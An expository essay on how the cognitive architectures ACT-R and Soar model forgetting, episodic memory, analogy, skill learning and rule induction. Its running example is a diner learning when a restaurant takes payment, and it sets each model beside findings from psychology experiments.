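As time passes, people forget a smaller fraction of what remains each day, though many people expect that fraction to stay constant, as in radioactive decay. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them after delays of up to 31 days. Anderson and Schooler found that a power function, 47.56 × T^−0.126 with T in hours, describes his results much better than steady decay does. On this curve the saving is about 32% after one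 day and 21% after a month.

They looked for the same shape outside the laboratory, in two years of *New York Times* headlines, in recordings of what people said to children, and in almost five years of Anderson's own email. A reader who sees "Qaddafi" in a headline has to remember who Qaddafi is, and Anderson has to remember a colleague who sends him a message. For each word or sender, they examined a stretch of 100 days (or 100 utterances) and then checked whether it appeared on the next day (or in the next utterance).

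In all three sources, the odds of an appearance fell as a power function of the time since the last one. The exponents were 0.73 for headlines, 0.77 for speech and 0.83 for email, so each doubling of the delay cut the odds by roughly 40 to 45%. The probability that a word would appear in headlines on the next day was about equal to the proportion of the past 100 days on which it had appeared there.

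These results explain why it could be sensible for the diner to forget the restaurant's rule slowly and to keep it longer if she eats there often, but they do not establish why memory works this way. Anderson and Schooler believe that the environment shaped memory, but they acknowledge that the match could be a coincidence. Memory may also shape the environment to some extent, because headlines, speech and email all come from people, who tend to write and talk about what is already on their minds.

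The base-level equation also gets spacing wrong. If the diner visits twice, with the second visit 10 hours ago, the equation makes the fact more available when the first visit was 11 hours ago than when it was 50 hours ago. But after a long delay, people usually remember better when the two encounters were further apart. Anderson and Schooler found a similar pattern in their sources. A word whose two appearances are weeks apart is more likely to return than one that appears twice in one week and then vanishes, probably because the story it belonged to is over.

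Pavlik and Anderson, in *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect*, corrected the equation by giving each encounter its own rate of decay. The memory of an encounter fades faster if the fact is already highly active, so the benefit of cramming is short-lived. But *The environmental basis of memory* (2023) tested existing mathematical models of memory on much larger samples of tweets and Reddit comments, and none of them predicted the patterns in the environment well. A new model did better, largely because it accounted for the span of time over which an item had occurred.

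### Recording the whole evening in Soar

ACT-R's equations apply to separate facts. If the diner learns the same fact on two evenings, the second evening adds a term to the sum, but there need be no separate record of either evening. Soar has one long-term store for facts, called semantic memory, and another for experiences, called episodic memory. Laird describes how the second store works:

1. Soar automatically saves snapshots of working memory, leaving out only the temporary workspaces that it opens when it gets stuck on a problem. According to the Soar tutorial, each episode gets a number that shows its place in the sequence.
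2. To recall something, production rules build a cue, which is a partial description of the episode they need, such as "at a restaurant counter, cashier holding out a hand".
3. Soar returns the most recent episode that fits the whole cue. If none does, it returns the one that fits best, and prefers the more recent of two equally good matches.
4. The rules can then ask for the next episode or the previous one, and so replay a longer stretch of experience.

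At her second pay-first restaurant, a diner whose memory worked this way could recall standing at the counter of the first. She could then go through the snapshots that followed and find that she had received a numbered ticket, chosen her own table and waited for someone to call her number, even if none of these details had seemed important at the time. Storing new snapshots also leaves old ones intact, whereas new learning in a neural network can overwrite what the network learned before.

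ACT-R has a single store for facts and experiences. A modeller can add a slot for the date or place to any chunk, but the model must then use reasoning steps to fill it in. Even then, no single chunk captures everything in working memory at one moment. Laird thinks the lack of a separate episodic store is the least fundamental of the main differences between the two architectures, since one could be added without redesigning the rest of ACT-R.

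Brain injuries provide some evidence that people need something like Soar's second store. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (Zhang, 2026) describes a patient without a working hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, who could not remember whether he had eaten breakfast but could hold an intelligent conversation using knowledge from before the injury. Such patients also find it extremely difficult to learn new facts, which suggests that people extract many of their facts from remembered episodes. But they must be able to learn facts in other ways too, because some people who suffered similar damage in early childhood have learned a normal range of facts at school while remembering little of their daily lives. Soar does not extract facts from episodes automatically, and its semantic memory gains a fact only when the model's rules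 store one.

Soar's episodic memory is in some ways too reliable to be a good theory of human memory. It recalls an episode from last year as completely as one from this morning, whereas ACT-R's equations describe memories that fade gradually. Soar also relies on the model's rules to trigger retrieval. A person at a second pay-first counter may be reminded of the first without trying to remember it, but Laird reports that only experimental versions of Soar have retrieved episodes spontaneously. ACT-R can retrieve a chunk without a request if the chunk's activation is high enough and no other retrieval is in progress.

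### Reminding and case-based reasoning

Schank thought reminding was the key to how people learn from single experiences. In *Dynamic Memory* (1982), he described a man who complained that his wife never cooked his steak as rare as he wanted. The complaint reminded a friend of a barber in England, many years earlier, who would not cut his hair as short as he had asked. The two cases had little in common except that someone asked for a service and the other person could provide it but thought the request too extreme.

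Schank's explanation was that people store an unusual experience together with the expectation that it violated. The diner expected to pay after eating, and this expectation failed. If it fails in the same way elsewhere, the failure reminds her of the first evening, and she can look for what the two places have in common. On this account, the exceptions in a frame are useful because they are stored with the default that failed and recalled when it fails again.

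Schank's students and colleagues turned the idea into case-based reasoning, a method in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one, adapting its solution, testing the result and storing it as a new case. Kristian Hammond's program CHEF, from the 1980s, did this with recipes. When asked for a stir-fry of beef and broccoli, it retrieved a recipe for beef and green beans and replaced the beans with broccoli. In a simulation of the cooking, the broccoli came out soggy. CHEF traced the problem to liquid from the beef, changed the recipe so that the two were fried separately, and recorded which features of the request predicted the problem. When later asked for a stir-fry of chicken and snow peas, it predicted the same problem and started from the corrected recipe.

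A single failure changed how CHEF handled a dish with none of the same main ingredients, so it learned from one experience in a strong sense. But CHEF could explain the sogginess only because Hammond had given it rules about how meat and vegetables behave when cooked, and it handled only cooking. *Extending Cognitive Architecture with Episodic Memory* (Nuxoll and Laird, 2007) describes Soar's episodic memory as a form of case-based reasoning that is independent of any task, since the snapshots can include whatever the program is doing. The drawback is that a snapshot does not show which of its details caused the outcome.

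### How one case maps onto another

After recalling the first evening, the diner needs a way to decide which parts of it apply to the new situation. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that people do this by matching relations, largely ignoring whether the things in those relations look alike. Suppose the diner stops for fuel late at night and remembers the restaurant. She had assumed that it took payment first because customers could easily slip out through the crowd.

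```
RESTAURANT                              PETROL STATION
smells of fish (restaurant)             smells of petrol (station)
supplies (restaurant, diner, meal)      supplies (station, driver, fuel)
can slip away (diner)                   can slip away (driver)
pays first (diner, restaurant)
CAUSE [can slip away (diner),
       pays first (diner, restaurant)]
```

SME, the program that implements Gentner's theory, begins by pairing statements that use the same relation. The two "supplies" statements match, which pairs the restaurant with the station, the diner with the driver and the meal with the fuel. The two "can slip away" statements also pair the diner with the driver, so the pairings are consistent. SME can pair each thing with only one other. If several consistent sets of pairings are possible, it favours the one with the most connected structure, especially structure held together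 by relations between relations, such as CAUSE.

SME then looks for statements about the restaurant that connect to the matched part but have no counterpart at the station. It finds the CAUSE statement, substitutes the new names and proposes that the driver will have to pay first because she could slip away. It does not carry over the smell of fish because nothing in the matched structure depends on it. The conclusion is only a guess, and a station with good cameras may let her pay afterwards. The match also depends on both descriptions using the word "supplies" for what restaurants and petrol stations do, so the worry about hand-coded inputs applies here too.

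In the 2017 paper that also describes CogSketch, Forbus and colleagues cite several experiments as evidence that people compare things in this way. When people draw conclusions from an analogy, they prefer those supported by a causal structure that both cases share. In one study, people read about imaginary creatures and then about a machine that resembled them. Two facts about the creatures could have carried over, but only one had a cause that also applied to the machine, and people tended to predict that one. People also prefer to match each thing in one case with only one thing in the other, as SME does.

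Experiments on differences are more revealing, because they separate structure mapping from the simpler idea that people compare lists of features. People are quicker to notice that two things are different when the things are very dissimilar, but quicker to name a particular difference when they are very similar. If people compared lists of features, they should find it easier to name a difference between a hotel and a spoon than between a hotel and a motel, since a hotel and a spoon differ in almost every way. Structure mapping predicts the opposite, because a hotel and a motel line up part by part, which makes a difference between two corresponding parts stand out.

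Forbus and colleagues also built models that reason by analogy. One learned to solve problems from an Advanced Placement physics exam, which American students take for university credit, and needed only one or two worked examples to apply what it had learned to new problems. It received the problems as formal statements rather than printed text, so the result is mainly evidence about reasoning rather than reading.

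These findings are good evidence that people represent relations and that comparison operates on them, but weaker evidence for discrete symbols. A model by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak represents things as patterns of activity across many units, and marks which thing plays which role by activating the corresponding units at the same time. Forbus and colleagues count it among the related approaches with empirical support. Deciding between this model and one with discrete symbols would require a case in which they predict different human behaviour.

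People are much better at using an analogy than at thinking of one. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in the early 1980s, people had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any ray strong enough to do so would also destroy healthy tissue. Without help, about 10% found the answer, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 30% solved it when they had just read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads, and about 75% did when they were also given a hint that the story might help.

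SME alone cannot explain this gap because it is given both cases to compare. Forbus and his colleagues therefore used it in a two-stage model of retrieval called MAC/FAC. The first stage quickly compares the new situation with everything in memory, counting how often each relation and property occurs but ignoring how they fit together. The second stage runs SME on the few best candidates. A story about an army shares little vocabulary with a problem about a tumour, so the first stage usually misses the story. The model predicts that people will mostly be reminded of superficially similar cases, and that remote remindings like the steak and the haircut will be rare. The diner is much more likely to be reminded of another seafood restaurant than of a petrol station.

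### Remembering what never happened

Human memories, unlike the stored cases discussed so far, are often inaccurate in systematic ways. The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked English readers to reproduce "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story, after delays ranging from minutes to years. Their versions, which he reported in *Remembering* (1932), became shorter and more conventional. Canoes turned into boats and seal hunting into fishing, and many readers dropped the ghosts or invented a reason for them. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a memory each time they recall it, using a few surviving details and their general knowledge. His methods were informal, but Erik Bergman and Henry Roediger repeated the experiment under stricter conditions in 1999 and found many of the same distortions.

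Errors also appear within minutes and with much simpler material. In *Creating False Memories* (1995), Roediger and Kathleen McDermott read students lists of words that were all associated with a missing word. One list, for example, included "bed", "rest" and "awake" but not "sleep". In one experiment, students wrote down the words immediately afterwards and included the missing word 40% of the time. In a second experiment with longer lists, the figure was 55%. On a later test, students could say that they specifically remembered hearing a word or just knew it had been on the list. For lists they had already tried to recall, they claimed to remember hearing 58% of the missing words and 57% of the words they had really heard.

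ACT-R can explain part of this. Every word on the list is associated with "sleep", so activation spreads to "sleep" from each word the students think of. This makes "sleep" likely to come to mind, but a further mechanism has to explain why the students believe they heard it. ACT-R also has a process called blending, which combines all the chunks that fit a cue, weighted by their activation. If the diner tries to recall what she paid at the seafood restaurant, blending might give her an average of several bills, a sum she never paid. This is a kind of reconstruction, but it combines values slot by slot, whereas Bartlett's readers changed one part of the story to make sense of another.

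A snapshot in Soar is a copy of working memory, and retrieving it does not change it. Working memory contains the program's interpretation as well as what its sensors detected, so if the diner wrongly concluded at the time that the cashier was rude, the snapshot would preserve the mistake. Distortion could also build up later if production rules filled the gaps in a recalled episode and left the result in working memory for the next snapshot to record. But the modeller would have to write those rules, and a sufficiently precise cue could still retrieve the unchanged original. People do not seem to have such an original, since the students in the experiment by Bower and colleagues were already misremembering their stories after half an hour.

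### Knowing about one's own memory

The students' confidence raises another problem, because neither architecture explains much about how people judge their own memories. People can tell that a face is familiar without knowing whose it is, feel that a name is on the tip of the tongue, estimate how hard something will be to learn, and distinguish remembering an event from merely knowing that it happened. Laird lists all these abilities as missing from ACT-R and Soar.

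The information a model needs is often present in the architecture but unavailable to the model's own reasoning. ACT-R computes the activation of every chunk, which would be a natural measure of familiarity, but its production rules cannot read the value. At best, a model can detect whether a retrieval was fast or slow. Laird suggests that the architecture could let the rules read activation but not change it. He also suggests that a failed retrieval could return a signal that the answer is probably in memory, which would correspond to the tip-of-the-tongue feeling.

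He suggests that a model with two stores could count an answer as remembered if it came from episodic memory and as known if it came from semantic memory. This is difficult to accept as it stands, because Roediger and McDermott's students claimed to remember hearing words that were never read to them. No accurate episode could have been the source, so either the episodic store can contain invented events or people judge by something other than the source, such as how vivid or detailed the memory seems.

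Another gap is the ability to judge elapsed time. A person can usually say whether she ate at a restaurant last week or several years ago, although she may be wrong by months. ACT-R has an optional module for estimating short intervals, but according to Laird, neither ACT-R nor Soar has a mechanism for longer ones. ACT-R's base-level equation uses the time since every encounter, but a model has no access to those times, so they can't be used to date the last visit to Legal Seafood. Soar's numbered episodes preserve the order of events, but a program that read dates off those numbers would never make the errors that people make. A model of the diner would therefore need a less reliable way to judge how long ago she stood at the counter.

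## How practice turns knowledge into skill

When the diner goes back to Legal Seafood, she remembers that the restaurant takes payment first and works out that she should go to the till before looking for a table. After a dozen visits she walks straight to the till, usually without recalling anything. ACT-R and Soar both explain this change by building new production rules from earlier reasoning. They differ in what triggers a new rule and how soon the rule affects behaviour.

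### One decision in two architectures

An ACT-R model of an early visit might use the stored fact (restaurant: Legal Seafood; payment: before the meal) and two general rules, in which R can be any restaurant:

```
RULE 1   IF    I have just entered restaurant R
         THEN  try to recall when R takes payment

RULE 2   IF    I have just entered restaurant R, and I have
               recalled that R takes payment before the meal
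         THEN  go to the till
```

When two rules act one after the other, ACT-R combines them. It removes the attempt to recall, which only served to supply something that Rule 2 needed, and writes the recalled information directly into a new rule:

```
MERGED   IF    I have just entered Legal Seafood
         THEN  go to the till
```

Modellers of human behaviour assume that selecting and applying a rule takes about 0.05 seconds. If recall takes 0.46 seconds, as in the earlier example of a fact the diner had met three times, the two general rules and the recall take 0.56 seconds in total, while the merged rule takes 0.05 seconds. The merged rule works at only one restaurant, but ACT-R keeps the two general rules for the others.

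ACT-R rarely uses the merged rule at first. Every rule has a utility, a number that estimates how worthwhile it is, and when several rules match, the model usually picks the one with the highest utility. A merged rule normally starts at zero. Each time the old rules act in sequence again, ACT-R creates the same merged rule again and moves its utility closer to that of Rule 1:

U_merged ← U_merged + α(U_old − U_merged)

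The learning rate α is usually 0.2. If Rule 1 has a utility of 10, the merged rule's utility is 2.0 after one repetition, 6.7 after five and 8.9 after ten. Random noise affects every choice. With the noise set to 1, the model would pick the merged rule less than 1% of the time after one repetition, 9% after five and 32% after ten. From then on, the merged rule gains an advantage because it reaches rewards sooner, and ACT-R discounts rewards by the time it takes to reach them.

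Soar divides the same decision into smaller pieces. Some rules propose actions, others compare the proposals, and others carry out the chosen action. Suppose the diner has two rules for proposing actions:

```
PROPOSE  IF    I have just entered a restaurant
         THEN  propose finding a table

PROPOSE  IF    I have just entered a restaurant with a till by the door
         THEN  propose going to the till
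```

She has no rule for choosing between the two proposals, so Soar reaches an impasse. As Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, explains, an impasse can also arise because no rule proposes anything, or because Soar has selected an action but has no rule for carrying it out. In the diner's case, the impasse leads to a new rule as follows:

1. Soar opens a subgoal, a temporary workspace for settling the choice. Rules in the subgoal can use everything in the original situation.
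2. One rule recalls when Legal Seafood takes payment. Another concludes that going to the till is better than finding a table.
3. This preference settles the choice, and Soar deletes the workspace.
4. Soar traces the preference back through the rules that produced it. Whatever those rules tested in the original situation becomes a condition of the new rule. If they tested something that existed only in the subgoal, Soar traces that back too.

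```
LEARNED  IF    I have just entered Legal Seafood, and finding a table
               and going to the till are both proposed
         THEN  prefer going to the till
```

The smell of fish is not among the conditions because no rule tested for it. If the diner had read a sign saying "Please pay first" instead of recalling a fact, the sign would be a condition of the learned rule, and the rule would work in any restaurant that had one. How general the rule is therefore depends on which facts her reasoning used, not on how many restaurants she has visited. Soar's developers call this process chunking, although it produces a rule rather than a memory chunk.

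A merged rule in ACT-R replaces two steps, whereas a learned rule in Soar can replace any number of steps. Soar also detects the impasse and opens the subgoal automatically. Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) had to write out this kind of control as extra rules when they translated a simple counting model from Soar to ACT-R in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models*.

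### How much repetition people need

Soar uses a learned rule as soon as its conditions match again, so the diner would go to the till as smoothly on her second visit as on her hundredth. That is convenient for a robot but implausible for a person. Laird reports that to fit human learning closely, he and his colleagues had to change Soar so that it used a rule only after learning it several times (Stearns, 2021).

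An earlier paper by Stearns, Laird and Assanie, *Applying Primitive Elements Theory for Procedural Transfer in Soar*, suggests why people might need the repetition. It models a 1986 experiment in which people calculated imaginary pollution ratings from water samples. One step was to multiply the "solid" value by the difference between two "lime" values. Participants did 50 trials of one procedure and then 50 of another. They were faster at the start of the second procedure than they had been at the start of the first, even when the two shared no calculations.

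If practice produced only rules like "at Legal Seafood, go to the till", it would not help with an unrelated task. The psychologist Niels Taatgen therefore proposed that rules consist of much smaller operations that many tasks share, such as copying a value from one place in working memory to another, or checking whether two values are equal. Practice joins operations that often occur together, and any task that needs the combination can then use it. Suppose one rule uses operations A, B and C, and another uses B, C and D. Joining B and C speeds up both rules, but a learner who immediately joins A and B gets a combination that only the first rule can use. The learner can avoid this by waiting to see which operations keep occurring together.

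The Soar model by Stearns and colleagues joined two elements only after they had occurred together a set number of times. Thresholds of 16 to 24 produced learning comparable to people's, but the researchers chose the threshold to fit the data. Unmodified Soar also had no way to keep count, so they wrote additional rules for counting and excluded those rules' running time from the comparison. Taatgen's model, an extension of ACT-R, has a similar weakness because it needs different timing settings for different tasks. In *Toward Unifying Cognitive Architecture and Neural Task Set Theories*, Stearns and Laird interpret this as a sign that the theory is missing part of the computation.

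### The power law of practice

People continue to improve long after they stop making mistakes. In one experiment that psychologists have often modelled, participants faced ten lights and ten buttons, and had to press the buttons that corresponded to whichever lights came on. There are 1,023 possible patterns of lights, and participants were still getting faster after 75,000 trials. Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, described such improvement with the power law of practice:

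T = B × N^−α

T is the time a trial takes, N is the number of trials so far, B is the time for the first trial, and α measures how quickly the person improves. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in practice halves the time. Someone who speeds up from ten seconds to five over the first ten trials needs another 90 to get down to 2.5.

Newell and Rosenbloom had compared this formula with an exponential curve in 1981, on 15 data sets from tasks ranging from motor skills to problem solving. The power law fitted better in all 15. They inferred that one mechanism explains all these kinds of practice, and proposed that people build ever larger patterns out of smaller ones. A pair of neighbouring lights often comes on together, so a learner who can treat it as a unit benefits on many trials. A particular arrangement of all ten lights comes up about once in 1,023 trials, so learning it hardly helps.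 Even if people learn new patterns at a constant rate, their progress slows because the remaining patterns are rarer.

Rosenbloom and Newell built this idea into a system of production rules, an ancestor of rule learning in Soar. The full model needed so much computation that it completed only nine trials, using five lights. They therefore simulated which patterns it would learn, and estimated that each trial would take 13 processing cycles plus 31 for every pattern used. A trial would take 168 cycles if it required five patterns and 44 if it required one. Over 72,633 simulated trials, the times followed a power law. But the model again learned much too fast if it learned at every opportunity. It would have mastered the whole task in about 3,400 trials, so it had to miss 99 out of 100 opportunities.

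The evidence for the power law later weakened. Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged each set of data across participants, and an average can have a different shape from every curve that goes into it. Suppose two people both start ten seconds above their best possible time. In each session, one removes half of her remaining excess and the other removes a tenth. Both curves are exponential, since each person removes a constant fraction. But their average excess falls by 30% in the first session, 12% in the sixth and about 10% in the eleventh, because the fast learner soon has almost nothing left to gain. Because this fraction shrinks with practice, the average looks like a power law.

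In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted curves to each person separately in 17 sets of data. For most people and conditions, the exponential fitted better. The two formulas they compared were

power: T = A + B × N^−r

exponential: T = A + B × e^−rN

where A is the fastest time the person could ever reach. Anderson (1999) mentions a related criticism, that most earlier fits had left out this limit, which puts the exponential at a disadvantage.

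This undermines Newell and Rosenbloom's argument in two ways. If the power law in the averages comes from averaging, it is not evidence of a common mechanism. Their theory also explained why learners should use up the most valuable patterns as they progress, so that each trial removes a smaller fraction of the remaining excess. In an exponential curve, that fraction stays constant. People may still build larger units from smaller ones, as the theory holds, but the shape of the curve is no longer evidence for the theory.

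In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the same 17 experiments and one on alphabet arithmetic, in which people check sums such as F + 9 = O by counting nine letters on from F. In most kinds of task, an exponential with a delay fitted best, meaning that people improved slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. One explanation for the delay is that people work out each answer until they can remember it. ACT-R could also produce a delay through merging, since a merged rule has almost no influence until repetition has raised its utility. But a large task involves many merged rules at different stages, and their separate delays might blur into a smooth curve.

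### Does practice add knowledge?

With the merged rule, the diner does what her two old rules and one stored fact already implied. Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, used Newell's knowledge level to separate this kind of improvement from learning in the ordinary sense. A system learns at the knowledge level if an observer has to attribute different knowledge to it over time to predict what it does. If the system only becomes more efficient, it learns at the symbol level. Dietterich also divided new knowledge into knowledge that follows logically from what the system has observed and knowledge that goes beyond it. If someone tells the diner that Legal Seafood takes payment first, she can deduce that she will have to pay before she eats there. If she concludes that all seafood restaurants do the same, an observer could not have predicted that conclusion from the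 principle of rationality alone, even knowing everything she has seen and heard.

Merging rules in ACT-R is symbol-level learning, and so is Soar's rule learning in the diner's case. Both architectures also have a separate mechanism for learning from reward, which goes beyond symbol-level learning. If an action repeatedly turns out well, the model comes to prefer it, even though its original rules did not imply that it would turn out well. Soar does not learn rules from choices that depended on such experience, because the same reasoning might lead to a different choice next time.

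Early versions of Soar had no separate memory for facts, so its developers tried to make rule learning store them. The obvious method fails. Suppose a friend tells the diner about Legal Seafood, and she thinks about the remark in a subgoal. When Soar traces the result back, it finds the remark itself and makes it a condition:

```
USELESS  IF    someone has just told me that Legal Seafood
               takes payment before the meal
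         THEN  Legal Seafood takes payment before the meal
```

This rule works only when somebody repeats the information. What she needs is a rule that supplies it when she has a question:

```
USEFUL   IF    I want to know when Legal Seafood takes payment
         THEN  the answer is "before the meal"
```

The solution was for Soar to construct the answer itself. In the subgoal, it generated possible answers from parts it already had, such as "before the meal" and "after the meal", and used the friend's remark only to decide which to keep. Soar did not count information that only guided a search as a reason for its result, so it left the remark out of the rule's conditions. The result was a useful rule that Soar's earlier knowledge did not imply.

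Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990) extended the method from memorising single facts to generalising from several examples. They proposed that speed-up, memorising and generalising all come from the same process of reconstructing knowledge. Speed-up uses only steps the system is already confident in. Memorising and generalising both need some steps that start out doubtful, and generalising also draws on additional knowledge. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes Soar's rule learning as able to produce inductive or deductive learning, depending on the steps in the subgoal. Rule learning can therefore store a conclusion that goes beyond what the system already knew, but other reasoning has to produce that conclusion. Storing facts as rules was also awkward, because Soar cannot inspect its own rules. The diner could answer a question about Legal Seafood, but she could not search everything she knew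 about restaurants for what they had in common. Soar's developers eventually added the separate stores for facts and episodes.

### Learning that people cannot put into words

The diner could have explained the payment rule long before she stopped having to think about it. In many experiments, people seem to learn without first being able to explain what they are learning.

In 1987 Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer showed people a light that could appear in four positions and asked them to press the key below it. One group saw a sequence of ten positions that repeated continuously, and another saw random positions. The group with the repeating sequence sped up far more. Nissen and Bullemer also tested patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory for recent events. These patients learned the sequence too, although they did not notice that anything was repeating.

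Arthur Reber had found something similar with artificial grammars in 1967. His participants memorised strings of letters that looked arbitrary but followed a small set of rules about which letter could come after which. He told them that there were rules only after they had memorised the strings, then asked them to judge whether new strings obeyed the rules. They were right nearly 80% of the time but could not say much about the rules. In 1992, Barbara Knowlton, Seth Ramus and Larry Squire gave a similar task to amnesic patients and healthy people. Both groups judged roughly two thirds of the new strings correctly, but the patients were worse at recognising the strings they had studied.

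The best-known results on motor skill come from H.M., a patient who could form almost no new lasting memories of events after brain surgery. Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which makes most people's hands go the wrong way at first. He made fewer and fewer errors over three days of practice and kept much of each day's improvement the next day, although he did not remember having done the task before. He also improved at keeping a stylus on a moving target, but remained worse at it than healthy people.

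A defender of symbolic models can reply that people may follow rules unconsciously. Native English speakers put adjectives in a consistent order without being able to state the rule, and symbolic models describe the form of knowledge, whether or not people are aware of it. ACT-R predicts that people will be unable to report their production rules, because its models can retrieve facts but not rules. It also predicts that illness could damage memory for facts without damaging memory for rules, or the reverse. In 1996 Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Squire found such a pattern in a task where people learned from feedback which combinations of cards predicted rain. Amnesic patients improved normally over the first 50 trials but remembered little about the session. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which affects brain structures that ACT-R associates with selecting rules, remembered the session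 but did not improve.

Reber's participants may not have learned rules at all. In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau had some people study only pairs of letters taken from the strings. These people later judged whole strings nearly as well as people who had studied the strings themselves, so much of the apparent knowledge of a grammar may be familiarity with fragments. Emile Servan-Schreiber and John Anderson built a model that stores larger and larger groups of letters and judges a new string by how well the stored groups cover it. This model is also symbolic, but it learns a collection of familiar pieces rather than a grammar. Familiarity with fragments does not easily explain why people still do better than chance when the test strings use entirely different letters, although they could do this by noticing abstract patterns, such as where a letter repeats.

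David Shanks and Mark St. John argued in 1994 that many studies underestimate what people are aware of. Someone who says she noticed no ten-item sequence may still have noticed that the far-left light usually follows the far-right one, which would be enough to help her respond faster. This objection is strong for healthy volunteers, who could easily have used knowledge that nobody asked them about, but weaker for patients who have trouble remembering the session.

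Amnesia is a harder problem for ACT-R than awareness is. Merging starts from facts that the model has retrieved, and one ACT-R model of sequence learning, by Christian Lebiere and Dieter Wallach, stores short stretches of the sequence as memory chunks. A patient who cannot store new facts should therefore struggle to learn the sequence. Perhaps merging needs a fact for only a few seconds, and most amnesic patients can remember one for that long. That could explain how H.M. turned Milner's instructions into skill. It is harder to apply to sequence learning, because nobody tells participants the order of the lights, and they have to connect events that recur only once every ten presses.

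A model that learns rules directly from trial and error would avoid the problem. Ji, van Rij and Taatgen describe one in *Simulating procedural discovery in early language acquisition*. It begins with general-purpose actions and almost no conditions for using them, and learns by association which action suits which context, so it needs no stored instructions. But this would explain only part of what H.M. learned. His hand became steadier and more accurate. A learned rule can send the command "move left" sooner, but it does not make the movement smoother, because ACT-R and Soar leave the control of movement to a separate motor component.

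### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. He rejected the view that acting intelligently means first considering a statement about what to do and then following it. Ryle pointed out that people can also consider a statement intelligently or stupidly. If considering it intelligently required first considering another statement, that statement would require another, and so on, and the person would never act.

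Production rules avoid this regress. When the diner enters Legal Seafood, the merged rule applies because its conditions match, and she doesn't have to consult anything else about how to use it. Even an ACT-R model that works from written-out instructions needs some rules that act on the instructions directly. To this extent, the architectures are consistent with Ryle's view that facts alone cannot produce action.

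Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. On their account, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows to be a way for her to ride. They answered Ryle's regress argument by pointing out that people constantly use facts without considering them. Someone who turns a doorknob uses her knowledge that turning it opens the door, but she need not think about it. They also argued that knowing how to do something differs from being able to do it, since a ski instructor may know how to perform a stunt that she cannot do herself.

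A person who watches a cyclist and is told "that is a way for you to ride" may correctly believe it and still fall off. To meet this objection, Stanley and Williamson added that the rider must think of the way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly a way of thinking about an action that is suited to doing it. Critics complain that this phrase covers everything Ryle thought was missing. A production rule is at least a definite proposal for what such a mode could be. Before merging, the diner has the information as a fact she can report, and afterwards she also has it in a form that triggers the action at the right moment. Stanley and Williamson could say that she has the same knowledge in a new form, much as Dietterich would say that she has learned only at the symbol level. Ryle would say that she has gained something that was never a fact, but both his description and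 theirs predict that she will walk to the till.

Researchers disagree about how to explain people who seem to gain a skill without knowing the relevant facts. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found that amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words as quickly as healthy people and kept the skill for three months, which they took as evidence for Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. The philosopher Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer replied in 2013 that H.M., a patient with amnesia, needed instructions each time he did a motor task. They argued that he could use the skill only after someone told him the relevant facts again, and that what lasted between sessions was finer control of his movements, which they do not count as knowledge.

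That reply is hard to apply to Nissen and Bullemer's patients, whose instructions mentioned only lights and keys. If the patients knew the order as a fact, they knew it without being able to report it. A symbolic model can represent such knowledge with a rule like "IF the last two lights were the fourth and the second, THEN get ready to press the third key". But connections that make one movement prepare the next could produce the same gain in speed without a rule, so the patients' speed alone is not enough to tell which they had.

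## How a general rule is inferred from a few examples

Practice makes the diner faster at Legal Seafood, but it does not help her work out when to pay at a restaurant she has never visited. Suppose she has paid first at three places, all seafood restaurants with a till by the door. She could infer that all seafood restaurants take payment first, that all restaurants with a till by the door do, or that only restaurants with both features do. Each rule fits all three visits, so she cannot use logic to choose among them.

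One proposal for how people choose a rule is program induction, in which a learner searches for a short program that reproduces the examples. Lake and colleagues used it to explain how people recognise a character they have seen only once. The rule "Seafood restaurants take payment first" is also a short program that takes a description of a restaurant and returns yes or no.

### Weighing short rules against specific ones

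Most models of program induction compare rules using Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory:

P(h | d) ∝ P(h) × P(d | h)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as a candidate rule, and d is the data, such as the examples so far. P(h) is the prior, the rule's probability before the learner sees any data, and it is higher for shorter rules. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the rule were true. Their product is proportional to the posterior, P(h | d), the rule's probability after the learner has seen the data.

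Imagine eight objects, one for each combination of colour (red or blue), size (large or small) and shape (round or square). Someone has a rule in mind and picks three times at random from the objects that satisfy it. All three picks are large and red, and they include both shapes. Let each rule's prior probability be proportional to 2^−n, where n is the number of terms in the rule.

| | "Red" | "Red and large" |
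|---|---|---|
| Terms | 1 | 2 |
| Objects that satisfy the rule | 4 | 2 |
| Prior | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Likelihood of the three examples | (1/4)³ = 1/64 | (1/2)³ = 1/8 |
| Prior × likelihood | 1/128 | 1/32 |

The odds of "red" against "red and large" therefore fall from 2:1 to 1:4. If the rule were simply "red", at least one small object would probably have turned up.

A single example would have left the two rules tied. Under this prior, each extra term halves a rule's prior probability, but it also halves the number of objects that satisfy the rule, which doubles the likelihood of each example. After one example the two effects cancel, so "red", "large", "red and large" and every other combination that fits are equally probable. This is a reasonable description of the diner, who could not tell after her first evening which features of the restaurant mattered. After three examples, each extra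 term that still fits makes a rule four times as probable.

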